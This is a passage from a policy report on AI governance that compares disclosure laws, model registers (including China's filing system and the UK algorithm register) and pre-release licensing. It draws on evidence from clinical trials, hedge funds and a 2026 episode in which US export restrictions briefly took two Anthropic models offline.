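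Developers therefore choose to keep much of this information secret. IBM may have found openness easier than larger developers would, since its Granite 3 8B model cost only about $10 million. Copyright lawsuits also give companies a reason to say little about their training data. Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

A list of data sources often reveals little about how a model behaves. Meta trained its Galactica model on carefully selected scientific publications, but the model still produced false scientific claims. Guha and colleagues therefore prefer disclosures about performance, such as a medical system's error rate for each group of patients. Hospitals can use these rates to choose a product, and doctors can use them to decide whether to order another test.

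### When disclosure works

Disclosure seems to require little work from a government because the developer collects and publishes the information. Officials can ask for whatever is "material" without first deciding what makes a model safe. Legislators can also agree on disclosure more easily. Those who disagree about banning police use of facial recognition may still agree that the police should say when they use it. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, which covers laws up to June 2026, the think tank CSIS found that modest state bills reflecting industry practice had passed while the most demanding ones had failed.

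Research on older disclosure laws suggests that for disclosure to work, people need to be able to understand the information, act on it and trust that someone can verify it. Many people ignore website cookie notices because they see so many. Fuel-efficiency figures help buyers choose between two similar minivans, but matter less when they are choosing between a minivan and a sports car. Food labels are easy to read, but American regulators stopped testing random samples. In 1994 a government audit office concluded that the accuracy of about 500,000 labels would depend largely on the food industry.

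Evidence from finance is mixed on how much enforcement matters. Guha and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Christensen, Hail and Leuz, which found that the benefits of new accounting disclosures were concentrated in places that also strengthened enforcement. Honigsberg (2019) found that hedge fund disclosure brought benefits without regulatory enforcement, but hedge funds have sophisticated investors.

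Securities disclosure also benefits from analysts who interpret company reports, investors who can sell their shares and shareholders who can sue over false statements. AI disclosure has analysts too, but it has only a partial equivalent of investors' ability to sell and little equivalent of shareholders' ability to sue.

Several universities and non-profit groups now analyze AI companies, and AI makes their work easier. Wan and colleagues used an AI agent to search for the public statements of six companies. The agent found more than the human researchers did on an average of 13 of 100 questions per company, and less on eight. The researchers still had to remove irrelevant results.

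Business customers can switch suppliers, and they seem to reward openness. The three highest-scoring companies in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. But many of the people an AI system can harm are not its customers. A job applicant can't choose the employer's hiring software, and the victims of a biological attack would have no say in which chatbot the attacker used. Disclosure protects them only if a journalist, regulator or legislator acts on it.

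The threat of a lawsuit is a weaker incentive in AI than in securities law. California's attorney general enforces SB 53, which carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Mondaq. For a company just above the law's revenue threshold of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Share prices were also of little help to the public in 2025, because none of the seven start-ups in the transparency index, including OpenAI and Anthropic, was publicly traded.

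### AI inventories in US agencies

A 2020 executive order required federal agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. The task was harder than it seemed. About thirty Stanford students had already spent more than a year compiling a similar list, and they had to deal with hundreds of agencies and officials whose ideas of what counted as AI varied widely.

The official inventories were inconsistent too. Guha and colleagues report that at most half of the agencies with demonstrable AI uses published one. Customs and Border Protection initially refused to classify its facial-recognition system as AI. Academic researchers who had already documented the system pointed out the omission, and the system was in the public inventory by August 2024. Large agencies found it easier to compile inventories than small ones. New York City had faced the same definition problem earlier, when officials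 worried that a city rule on automated decisions "would apply to every calculator and Excel document".

These agencies had no competitors to hide their systems from, yet their disclosures were incomplete. A law for companies would need a clear definition of the systems it covers, examples of borderline cases and an office to settle disputes. Officials could also find some omissions without outside researchers by comparing each list with purchasing records.

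### What the new laws require

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) explains that the framework must cover the developer's thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, cybersecurity, use of outside evaluators and response to incidents. The developer must review it every year, and must publish and explain any material change within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model.

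New York's amended law "closely tracks" California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody can yet judge compliance. The amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports.

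The EU relies more on reports to its regulator than on public disclosure. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign as a way of complying with the AI Act, developers send their safety frameworks and updates to the EU's AI Office. The Code mostly encourages publication rather than requiring it, though the Act itself does require developers to publish a summary of their training data.

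None of these regimes specifies what the public should learn about models that developers use internally, for example to write code or train other models. SB 53 requires developers to summarize the risks from internal use, but the summaries go to the state government. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose what tasks these models perform, how long they work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

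Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that disclosure could do harm. If a developer revealed that it had moved a large share of its computing to internal research, competitors might feel pressure to do the same. The researchers therefore propose publishing broad summaries and reserving sensitive details for regulators and trusted outsiders.

### What developers have published

Twelve developers published safety frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. All twelve explain how they will update their policies, but only nine say how often they will test their models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with SB 53.

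The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures openness more broadly. It scores companies on 100 criteria, with one point for each criterion met, on subjects from training data to the handling of misuse. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Scores that year ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney.

Part of the fall in scores may reflect changes in the index. Wan and colleagues rewrote many criteria and added companies, and only seven companies submitted reports, down from 14. The researchers compiled the other six reports themselves, and those scored about half as much on average, partly because outsiders can't find information that a company has never published. Still, some companies had stopped publishing information, such as AI21 Labs, which disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

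The 2025 index covers models that companies selected as of May 2025, before SB 53 or the EU duties applied. It therefore measures voluntary disclosure and can't show whether the new laws work.

### How disclosure fails, and how outsiders can tell

SB 53 gives developers a reason to avoid precise commitments. Suppose a developer promises monthly tests and thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of missing one. If the state would detect half of such failures and impose the maximum fine of $1 million, the expected fine is $50,000. Writing "regularly" instead of "monthly" removes most of that risk. Readers can spot a vague promise by asking what evidence would show that the developer had broken it. A legislature can limit the vagueness by requiring every framework to state certain figures, such as the maximum time between tests.

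*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) shows how a commitment can become less precise. One of Google DeepMind's risk thresholds originally concerned AI that could substantially speed up research, for example by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. A later version referred only to "historical rates", although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Zhu compared successive versions of safety frameworks and checked whether each developer's own account of a revision identified the changes:

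silent revision rate = material changes the account does not identify ÷ all material changes.

Developers published accounts of eight revisions, but these accounts did not disclose 252 of the 392 changes (64 per cent). They mentioned the general subject of 134 of these changes but not what had changed, and omitted the other 118 entirely. The accounts did not disclose 70 per cent of the changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

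The exact rate depends on how finely a researcher divides a document into commitments. When Zhu counted whole sections instead, the rate was 49 per cent. No second person coded the changes independently, and Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to code and check them, including those in Anthropic's own framework. The models' judgments often differed from Zhu's on whether an account was specific enough, but these differences changed the overall rates by only a few points.

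The rate was 60 per cent for three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 per cent for five afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had any effect. The law requires developers to justify a revision but not to list every change. Zhu recommends such a list or a marked-up copy. Anthropic published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, in which 58 of 86 material changes were silent.

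**Selective test results.** Companies publish capability tests more readily than risk tests. Of the 13 companies in the transparency index, 12 published capability tests, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only two gave outsiders the code and prompts needed to repeat the capability tests.

No company adequately disclosed how many test questions also appeared in its training data. A model that can solve 60 per cent of new questions will score about 68 per cent on a 1,000-question test if it has memorised 200 of the answers. Outsiders can detect this inflation by testing the model on new questions, and can spot omitted results by comparing the tests a company reports for successive models.

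Some secrecy is justified because publishing every detail of a safeguard can help people get round it. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and information whose release would endanger security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full text for five years, as JD Supra's *California SB 53* explains. This lets a regulator check later whether a redaction was justified.

Outsiders can compare what competitors publish. Eight of the 13 companies in the index described how they protect their models from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. A company that refuses to publish anything on the subject has a weaker case for secrecy when its competitors have published something.

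**Late or altered documents.** To tell whether a safety report was late, readers need a reliable publication date to compare with the model's release date. Using archived copies, Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had replaced a framework file without changing its version number or address. Two of the replacements contained material changes. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of its SB 53 framework, so readers can see its list of changes but can't check the list against the old text. A law could prevent both problems by requiring developers to number every version and keep old ones online.

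**Burdens on small firms.** Like securities law, SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties. Small size is not the only obstacle to disclosure, since the start-ups Writer and AI21 Labs scored 72 and 66 in the transparency index, well above Amazon and Google. Both start-ups chose to take part, so their scores don't show how much work a mandatory report would be for a company without spare staff. A regulator could find out by recording how many hours companies of different sizes spend on their reports and how often they miss deadlines.

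### The case for starting with disclosure

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy treats disclosure as part of a policy of "trust but verify". Bommasani and colleagues argue that the public and legislators know too little about AI companies, and that published information would help customers choose, make developers more accountable and give later legislators better evidence. A light disclosure requirement also gives developers little reason to shrink a training run to avoid it.

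Disclosure could also help legislators judge other rules, including compute thresholds, by showing how much compute developers use. In 2025, only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute they used for their final training run, and companies were most secretive about the models that outsiders believe used the most compute.

The main objection to disclosure rules is that information alone doesn't make a model safer. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intent" when catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's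 suspicions.

Published promises can also create false confidence. Guha and colleagues cite experiments in which advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and their clients felt less comfortable rejecting it. A customer who sees a long safety framework might likewise trust a developer more than its conduct justifies.

These objections apply more strongly to SB 53 than to the California report, which recommended outside evaluation and whistleblower protection as well as publication. SB 53 protects whistleblowers but doesn't require outside evaluation. Its disclosures can still reveal contradictions and abandoned promises, as Zhu's comparison did, but they can't show whether a developer carried out the tests it describes.

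## Registration with the government

A developer may be unwilling to publish everything that officials need to know, such as how it trained an unreleased model. With registration, it gives that information to the government instead. Guha and colleagues liken registration to ticking a box: officials learn who is carrying out an activity and can respond if something goes wrong, but they don't decide in advance whether to allow it.

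The Foreign Agents Registration Act, an American law on people who act for foreign principals, is a typical registration law. An agent must register with the Justice Department within ten days of agreeing to the work and may not begin before registering. The agent must later report changes and file supplements. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. A register of AI systems needs the same elements: someone responsible for filing, a list of required contents, a deadline, a rule for updates and a penalty.

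### Registers of models and registers of uses

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed a register for models near or slightly above the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, about each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model itself. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be illegal, which would give customers a reason to ask for proof of registration.

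Hadfield and colleagues expect almost all the developers that comply to be harmless. They think the register would still help expose the others, because a firm that avoids such a simple duty deserves scrutiny. But a firm that never files would not appear in the register, so officials would have to find it some other way, such as through data-centre records.

The proposal is also closer to licensing than its name suggests. The minimum penalty for a deceptive or inadequate filing would be removal from the register, after which nobody could lawfully use the model. An official who can remove a model for inadequate paperwork has much of the power of a licensing agency. A drafter who only wants to collect information could rely on fines and leave removal to a court.

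The EU database covers sensitive uses rather than the most advanced models. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement to register them before putting them on the market. Most entries are public, but those on law enforcement and migration are not. An earlier draft would also have created public entries for foundation models, the general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Hadfield and colleagues objected that this would expose commercial details.

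Deciding which uses belong in a register is hard. Hospitals, for example, have long used software to support clinical decisions, and it is unclear how much of that software counts as AI. A burdensome register could also delay useful tools in health care, where patients might gain most from them.

*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) examines official documents and published register entries from China and the United Kingdom. The table compares the two countries' systems with the 2023 proposal and the EU database.

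| | 2023 proposal | EU database | China's filing for large models | UK algorithm register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who files | Developers of the most advanced models | Providers of high-risk systems | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Central government departments and some other public bodies |
| Main contents | Size, training methods, data, known capabilities | Provider, purpose and status of the system | Security self-assessment, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions | How the tool works, its purpose and its impact |
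| When | Before deployment | Before sale or use | Before public launch | Not a condition of deployment |
| Updates | Not specified | Provider keeps the entry current | Within ten working days | After a substantive change, as the organisation judges |
| Failure to file | Use becomes illegal | Fines | Blocked launch, removal or fines | No formal penalty |
| Public access | Some information, but not trade secrets | Most entries | Brief summaries | Full entries |

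The British register was voluntary in 2022 and had fewer than ten entries. It became mandatory for central government in February 2024 and had about 80 entries by 2025. A duty to register can therefore lead some public bodies to file even without penalties, but a company with competitors has more reason not to file.

### How many staff a register needs

Guha and colleagues warn that a broad register could overwhelm its staff. They point to Hugging Face, which hosted more than 120,000 models when they wrote and has since passed two million. The number of staff needed is

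staff = models × share that must register × hours per filing ÷ hours an official works in a year.

The table assumes 1,600 working hours a year. The shares and review times are invented.

| Rule | Share that must register | Hours per filing | Staff for 120,000 models | Staff for 2 million models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, full review | 0.01 per cent | 40 | 0.3 | 5 |
| Broad, brief check | 5 per cent | 4 | 15 | 250 |
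| Broad, full review | 5 per cent | 40 | 150 | 2,500 |

Out of two million models, the narrow rule covers 200. That is close to Epoch AI's central forecast for the number of models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030, although many of the largest models are not on Hugging Face. The broad rule covers 100,000. If the developer of each of those models also filed two updates a year and an official spent an hour on each update, the agency would need another 125 people.

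The more filings an agency with a fixed budget receives, the less time it can spend on each. A team of 36, the size of the European Commission's AI evaluation unit in summer 2026, could spend 288 hours on each of 200 filings, but only about 35 minutes on each of 100,000. In 35 minutes an official can confirm that a form is complete, but not that it is true. Guha and colleagues add that some claims about a model need an in-depth audit, which the agency may have no power to carry out. If the agency is small, drafters should keep the register narrow or accept that most entries will go unverified.

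### Clinical trials: a register without enforcement

American law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials to record their results in a federal database, ClinicalTrials.gov. The journal *Science* investigated compliance with a 2017 reporting rule by examining more than 4,700 trials whose results were due, according to Clinical Research News' *Missing Data On ClinicalTrials.gov Shows Failure Of Research Culture* (2020). Guha and colleagues report that almost 55 per cent of the trials in the sample broke the reporting requirements.

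The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could fine a sponsor up to $12,103 a day, or about $4.4 million a year, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could cut off grants. At the time of the investigation, neither agency had used its penalty.

A later audit of trials funded by the NIH found much the same. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the US health department, checked whether the NIH had received results due in 2019 and 2020 on time. Of 72 trials, results were submitted on time for 35, late for 12 and not at all for 25, according to Endpoints News' *HHS inspector general*, so 51 per cent missed the deadline. The NIH continued to fund new research by people who had not reported their earlier results.

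Modest enforcement seems to have worked when officials tried it. The FDA sent some sponsors preliminary notices about missing information, and RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports that the median time to submission after 57 such notices was 22 days. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, counted only five formal notices of noncompliance and says they were also highly successful. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many of these sponsors would have reported anyway. Still, letters take little effort to send, and officials can already see in the database which results are overdue.

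An AI register could help officials detect selective reporting of test results. Guha and colleagues suggest that developers register their planned tests before deployment, including the datasets and measures they will use. If a developer registers six tests and later reports four, an official can ask about the other two without knowing anything else about the model.

### Hedge funds: a register that changed behaviour

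Registration had better results among hedge funds, which are private investment funds for institutions and wealthy people. Honigsberg (2019), in *Hedge Fund Regulation and Fund Governance*, studied three changes in American rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) required most unregistered funds to register in 2004, a court struck down that rule in 2006, and the SEC adopted a new requirement in 2011. Honigsberg compared the affected funds with funds that had been registered throughout, to separate the effects of the rules from market-wide changes.

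Honigsberg looked for two suspicious patterns because nobody can observe false reporting directly. One was a surplus of small monthly gains over small losses, which suggests that managers reported slight losses as gains. The other was unusually high returns in December. Both measures can misclassify an honest fund, but they are useful for comparing large groups of funds.

Misreporting fell at funds that had to register. It rose at funds that withdrew their registration after the court decision, though these funds chose to withdraw and may have differed from the rest. *Regulatory oversight and return misreporting by hedge funds* (2016) found a similar rise among funds that withdrew. It found no change among foreign funds exempt from the rule, which makes a general trend a less likely explanation for the findings.

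Honigsberg attributes part of the improvement to auditors. Registered funds had to state publicly whether they had an auditor and name it, and many then hired one or changed firms. Misreporting fell most at those funds. It also fell at a group of funds that had to make the disclosures after 2011 but faced no routine inspections. The study is therefore partly evidence that public disclosure reduces misreporting, and a confidential AI register would not put the same pressure on developers.

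Publicity cannot be the whole explanation, because ClinicalTrials.gov is public too. Hedge fund investors could act on what they read, and they put more money into funds that began audits. Managers also signed their filings under penalty of perjury, and the SEC inspected between 11 and 18 per cent of advisers a year. By contrast, trial sponsors that failed to report results usually kept their funding. An AI register is more likely to change behaviour if customers, funders or officials withhold something from developers that file late or falsely. Hadfield and colleagues' proposed ban on using unregistered models would give customers that role, but it would punish only missing registrations unless officials also checked what developers filed.

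### China's filing system

China has the largest working registration system. It began in 2022 with algorithms that recommend content, and later rules extended it to generative AI. Companies now face two overlapping procedures, an older one for algorithms and a more demanding one for large models that serve the public.

Under the older procedure, a company identifies itself and the person responsible for the algorithm, describes the product and its number of monthly users, and completes a security self-assessment. The questions vary with the type of algorithm. For example, they cover manipulation and bias for recommendation systems, and misinformation and national security for generative ones. Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 organisations by November 2025, and 76 per cent of the organisations had only one entry.

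Large models go through further checks. Companies give provincial officials test accounts before launch, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024. Officials or their contractors try the model, and the company may have to retrain it several times before they are satisfied. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* reports that the review usually takes two to five months. Specialist firms write the application documents for a fee, and at least one offers a refund if the application fails.

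The number of large-model services to complete this process rose from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later, according to Cui (2025). It reached 748 by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), and 1,245 by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had also used a simpler procedure to register 955 applications that call an approved model.

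Approvals rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. These figures do not show how long the queue is, because the regulator publishes only successful filings. One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that officials were struggling with the volume and were considering fully reviewing only high-risk models.

Updates may be a weak point. Companies have ten working days to report a change to the information they filed. The Cyberspace Administration listed only one changed filing for September and October 2026, when it had already registered more than 1,100 services. Companies adjust their models far more often than that. The regulator may announce only changes to a service's public details, or companies may leave most changes unreported.

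### Registration in name, licensing in effect

Scholars have disagreed about whether this is a registration system or an approval system. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices, and Matt Sheehan, who wrote that officials withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The text of the 2022 rules supports Zhang's reading, since it lets a company file up to ten working days after it starts providing a service.

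Separating the two procedures resolves most of the disagreement. The older one is mostly a formality, but the one for large models is in effect a licence, because a company cannot lawfully offer its chatbot to the public until officials accept the filing. Pi and colleagues also describe the system as pre-market approval. Some app stores require a filing number before they list a product. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, says the regulator may take down public services that have not filed.

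The system shows that a government can review over a thousand AI services before launch, but it is much weaker evidence that such reviews prevent catastrophic harm. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed agreed that officials focus on political and other content, so a model could pass those tests and still help someone make a weapon.

The procedure also gives companies a reason to avoid it. Bit Wise suggests that some may sell to businesses instead of the public, or launch abroad while they wait. But local governments offer incentives to register, such as Shenzhen's subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

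### Linking reports to a model

A register gives each model a name that everyone can use. Suppose five hospitals buy diagnostic products with different brand names, all built on the same model, and each reports two similar errors. If each product's entry names the underlying model, officials see ten errors with a possible common cause, rather than the five small problems they would see without a register, and they know which developer to call. This is why Guha and colleagues treat light registration as a complement to incident reporting.

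China already requires an application that uses an approved model to display the model's name and filing number, either prominently or on the product's details page. Other countries could adopt this rule without adopting China's approval process. If several agencies kept separate registers, they would need a shared numbering system. Otherwise, health and finance officials might never notice that they were investigating the same model.

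The entry also has to record which version of the system was in use and when. A report about an error in March is of little help if the register describes only the June version. Keeping a dated description of each version would solve this with little extra work.

### The burden on independent researchers

Much of what governments know about large models comes from academics and open-source developers, who test models, modify them and publish the results. If a research group released ten modified models a year and each filing took 40 hours, the group would spend 400 hours on forms, a quarter of one person's working year. A large company could give the task to its legal department. If the group released fewer models as a result, the register would create a regulatory mismatch, because officials would know less than they did without it.

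Read literally, a ban on using unregistered models would stop a researcher from running one to find out whether it is dangerous. Drafters could exempt testing by qualified researchers and let a group register a family of similar models in a single filing.

Which models are registered also depends on when the duty begins. In May 2024 the Chinese news site 36kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45 per cent had completed registration. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions, and Bit Wise notes that some of these institutions may never have tried to file because they did not plan to offer their models to the public. A duty that begins with a public service exempts such research, but it also misses a powerful model that a company uses only internally. A legislature could instead require registration for any public service in a sensitive area and for any model above a high compute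 threshold, whether or not the developer releases it.

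## Licensing before development or release

A company that needs a licence has to wait for officials to decide, and they can refuse, whereas one that has registered a model can usually go ahead without waiting. The proposals for AI licences that Guha and colleagues review differ in whether they would require permission to train a model, to release it, or to work in the field at all.

| Licence | When officials decide | What the applicant has to show | What it can miss |
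|---|---|---|---|
| To develop | Before training starts | Protection against theft and an assessment of the training run's risks | Abilities that nobody predicted |
| To deploy | After training, before wide release | Test results and safeguards for the finished model | Theft, and use inside the company |
| To practise | Before a company or person starts work | Qualifications, or company-wide compliance | A dangerous model from a qualified developer |

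The Warren–Graham bill of 2023 would have required "dominant" platforms to hold a licence to operate, and their top executives to certify compliance every year. Because the bill measured dominance by users and sales, it would not have covered OpenAI before ChatGPT made the company famous. Some organisations have also called for professional standards or licences for the people who build AI systems.

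### The case for approval first

Recalls and court-ordered compensation can deal with faulty cars and most accidents, but not with the worst harms that AI might cause. A developer that publishes a model's parameters cannot retrieve the copies, and no company could afford to compensate everyone harmed by a pandemic.

Competition also discourages developers from voluntarily holding a model back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned of a commercial "race to the bottom". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with him about the problem but opposes his influence over the solution.

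In 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed a licence to deploy, modelled on the approval of new drugs. If advanced models posed a severe enough risk to public safety, a developer would have to show that its model met safety standards before releasing it widely. They thought a licence to develop might be necessary too, because thieves could steal a model before its release, or it could leak during a small trial. A company might also use a model only internally, for example to create inventions that it sells separately, and so never need permission to deploy it. The licence to develop would depend on security measures, a risk assessment before training and a record of incidents.

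The Blumenthal–Hawley framework would have given licensing decisions to an independent oversight body. Companies that wanted to develop sophisticated general-purpose models, or AI for high-risk situations, would have had to describe their models, test them before release, manage their data and risks, report incidents and submit to audits. *An FDA for Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Andrew Tutt, had already proposed an agency like the FDA to review algorithms before companies could sell them.

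All these proposals make the developer, which knows the most about the model, produce the evidence. If the evidence is unclear, the model stays off the market, whereas a law that only lets officials block dangerous models would allow its release.

### Where licensing stood in 2026

By 2026 most American legislators had turned to lighter requirements than licensing. CSIS found an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft from June, relied on transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent verification. In September Semafor reported that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on a bipartisan bill, which Cruz said would address catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats.

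President Trump signed an executive order in early June that invites developers to let the government vet their most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary, and as Koonin (2026) explains in *Regulating AI Development*, the order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the government forced two models off the market anyway. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the White House that users could bypass the model's safeguards. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) reports that Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was answering a government request for feedback. Officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

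The US government ordered Anthropic to prevent foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. Anthropic said the order did not specify the security concerns. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process "grounded in technical facts" (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the concerns (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

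On 30 June, after a review, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then the White House was also seeking limits on OpenAI's latest models. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) describes growing criticism of the policy. For 18 days, Anthropic had in effect needed a licence, with no published standard to meet and no deadline for the decision.

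### Writing the standard

A test before release works best when it resembles the way people will use the product, but a general-purpose model has no fixed use to imitate. Car crash tests, by contrast, imitate common accidents. Even there, a poor imitation can leave some people less safe. A focus on dummies with male anatomy may help explain why women fare worse in real crashes.

An agency could instead write the standard around a few dangers, such as a model's ability to help with pathogens, which a capability trigger might test for. That standard would not cover fairness in hiring or accuracy in medicine, so other laws would have to. Guha and colleagues also suggest trying out standards in a "regulatory sandbox", where companies test new products under official supervision. Financial regulators have used such pilots to improve their rules.

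### Judging the evidence

Officials then have to decide how much testing is enough. Suppose a safeguard fails with probability p on each attempt to get round it, and the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. For testers to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, that chance has to be at most 5 per cent, which requires about

n = 3 ÷ p.

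To show that a safeguard fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, testers would need about 300,000 attempts without a failure. Software can run that many, but the result only covers attempts like those in the test. Attackers look for new methods, and once one attacker finds a method that works, others can copy it. Anthropic had assured officials that Fable 5 was safe, but the officials began to doubt its safeguards within days of its release.

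Testing before release is less reliable for AI models than for drugs, because people may deliberately try to defeat a model's safeguards. Koonin adds that a drug has an identifiable composition and a mechanism that researchers can test. A licence for an AI model should therefore depend on both the results of tests before release and how quickly the developer can detect and fix a failed safeguard afterwards.

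### Deciding which updates need a new licence

Developers update their models to fix errors and keep up with changing conditions, but an update can also add a dangerous ability or weaken a safeguard. If a developer updates a model every month and each review takes ten months, ten versions will be waiting for approval at any time.

The FDA has the most experience with this problem. By August 2024 it had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI. It authorised the first in 1995, and the annual number rose from 64 in 2018 to 221 in 2023. The agency cleared most of these devices after their makers showed them to be substantially equivalent to devices already on sale. A model with new abilities may have no such equivalent, so the number of devices is weak evidence of how many advanced models an agency could review.

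The FDA's approach to updates is a more useful precedent. In a "predetermined change control plan", a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make to a device. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might use newer images to retrain software that reads chest scans. But it would need new approval to use the software on a different group of patients, because a medical system can perform much worse on people unlike those in its training data.

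An AI agency could approve similar plans. A plan might let a developer correct errors and strengthen safeguards freely, but require a new review before the developer connects the model to laboratory equipment or adds more than a stated amount of reinforcement learning. Loosening a safeguard is a harder case because it can restore legitimate uses. Anthropic, for example, cut Fable 5's biology blocks to reduce false alarms. The plan could allow such a change if the model still passed a fixed set of misuse tests. Guha and colleagues warn that the right amount of flexibility probably depends on the application, so a plan that suits medical software may not suit self-driving cars.

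### Revoking a licence

An agency can revoke the licence of a model that runs only on its developer's computers, and the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, revoking the licence stops the developer from distributing more copies but does not affect the copies people already have. Officials should therefore treat a licence to publish parameters as permanent and ask for stronger evidence before granting it.

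Wide use makes even a hosted model harder to withdraw. If a thousand hospitals rely on it to process records, switching it off overnight could hurt patients. An agency that expects such disruption may hesitate to act, and developers may count on that. A licence could reduce the problem by limiting the number of users at first and requiring important customers to keep a substitute ready. It could also let officials disable one dangerous function while the rest of the model keeps running.

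### How review times compare with AI progress

The median review of a standard drug application in the United States took 10.1 months in 2018. METR reported in November 2026 that the "time horizon" of AI models doubles about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. During a review, time horizons therefore grow by a factor of

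2^(months of review ÷ 3.6).

| Review | Length | Doublings | Growth in time horizons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary vetting under the June 2026 order | Up to 1 month | 0.3 | 1.2-fold |
| China's filing process for large models | 2 to 5 months | 0.6 to 1.4 | 1.5- to 2.6-fold |
| Median US review of a standard drug, 2018 | 10.1 months | 2.8 | 7-fold |
| Median US drug review, 1986–1992 | 2.8 years | 9.3 | About 650-fold |

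If licensing took as long as drug review did in 2018, a model that could manage ten-hour tasks when its developer applied would reach the public when newer models could manage 70-hour tasks. Officials might also have written their tests for much weaker models.

The comparison doesn't show that the public would be worse off. METR's measure mostly concerns software tasks, and a longer time horizon is not the same as greater danger. The model does not change during the review, and if every domestic developer has to wait, none falls behind another. Supporters of licensing might welcome the delay because it gives hospitals, software companies and others time to prepare. The argument for speed is strongest when people can get an equally capable model from a developer that does not need a licence.

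Faster reviews can also be weaker. Guha and colleagues cite researchers who found that the FDA may have shortened its drug reviews partly by relying on less evidence.

### Unlicensed and foreign models

Developers have a much stronger reason to evade a slow licensing process than a duty to publish documents. In the earlier worked example, a developer valued each tenfold increase in training compute at $400 million. Suppose the developer also loses $10 million in sales for each week its model is under review. A one-month review costs about $43 million, so the developer would shrink planned runs of up to about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP to stay below a threshold of 10^26. A review of 10.1 months costs about $440 million, so the developer would shrink runs of up to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. That range includes runs as large as those Sacks attributes to the leading models.

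Some developers would ignore a licensing law. Guha and colleagues note that people fly aircraft and use pesticides without the required licences, and they expect unlicensed AI to be especially hard to stop. The methods and software are freely available, and small models keep improving. Governments have also struggled to control software exports, which is one reason they now concentrate on chips.

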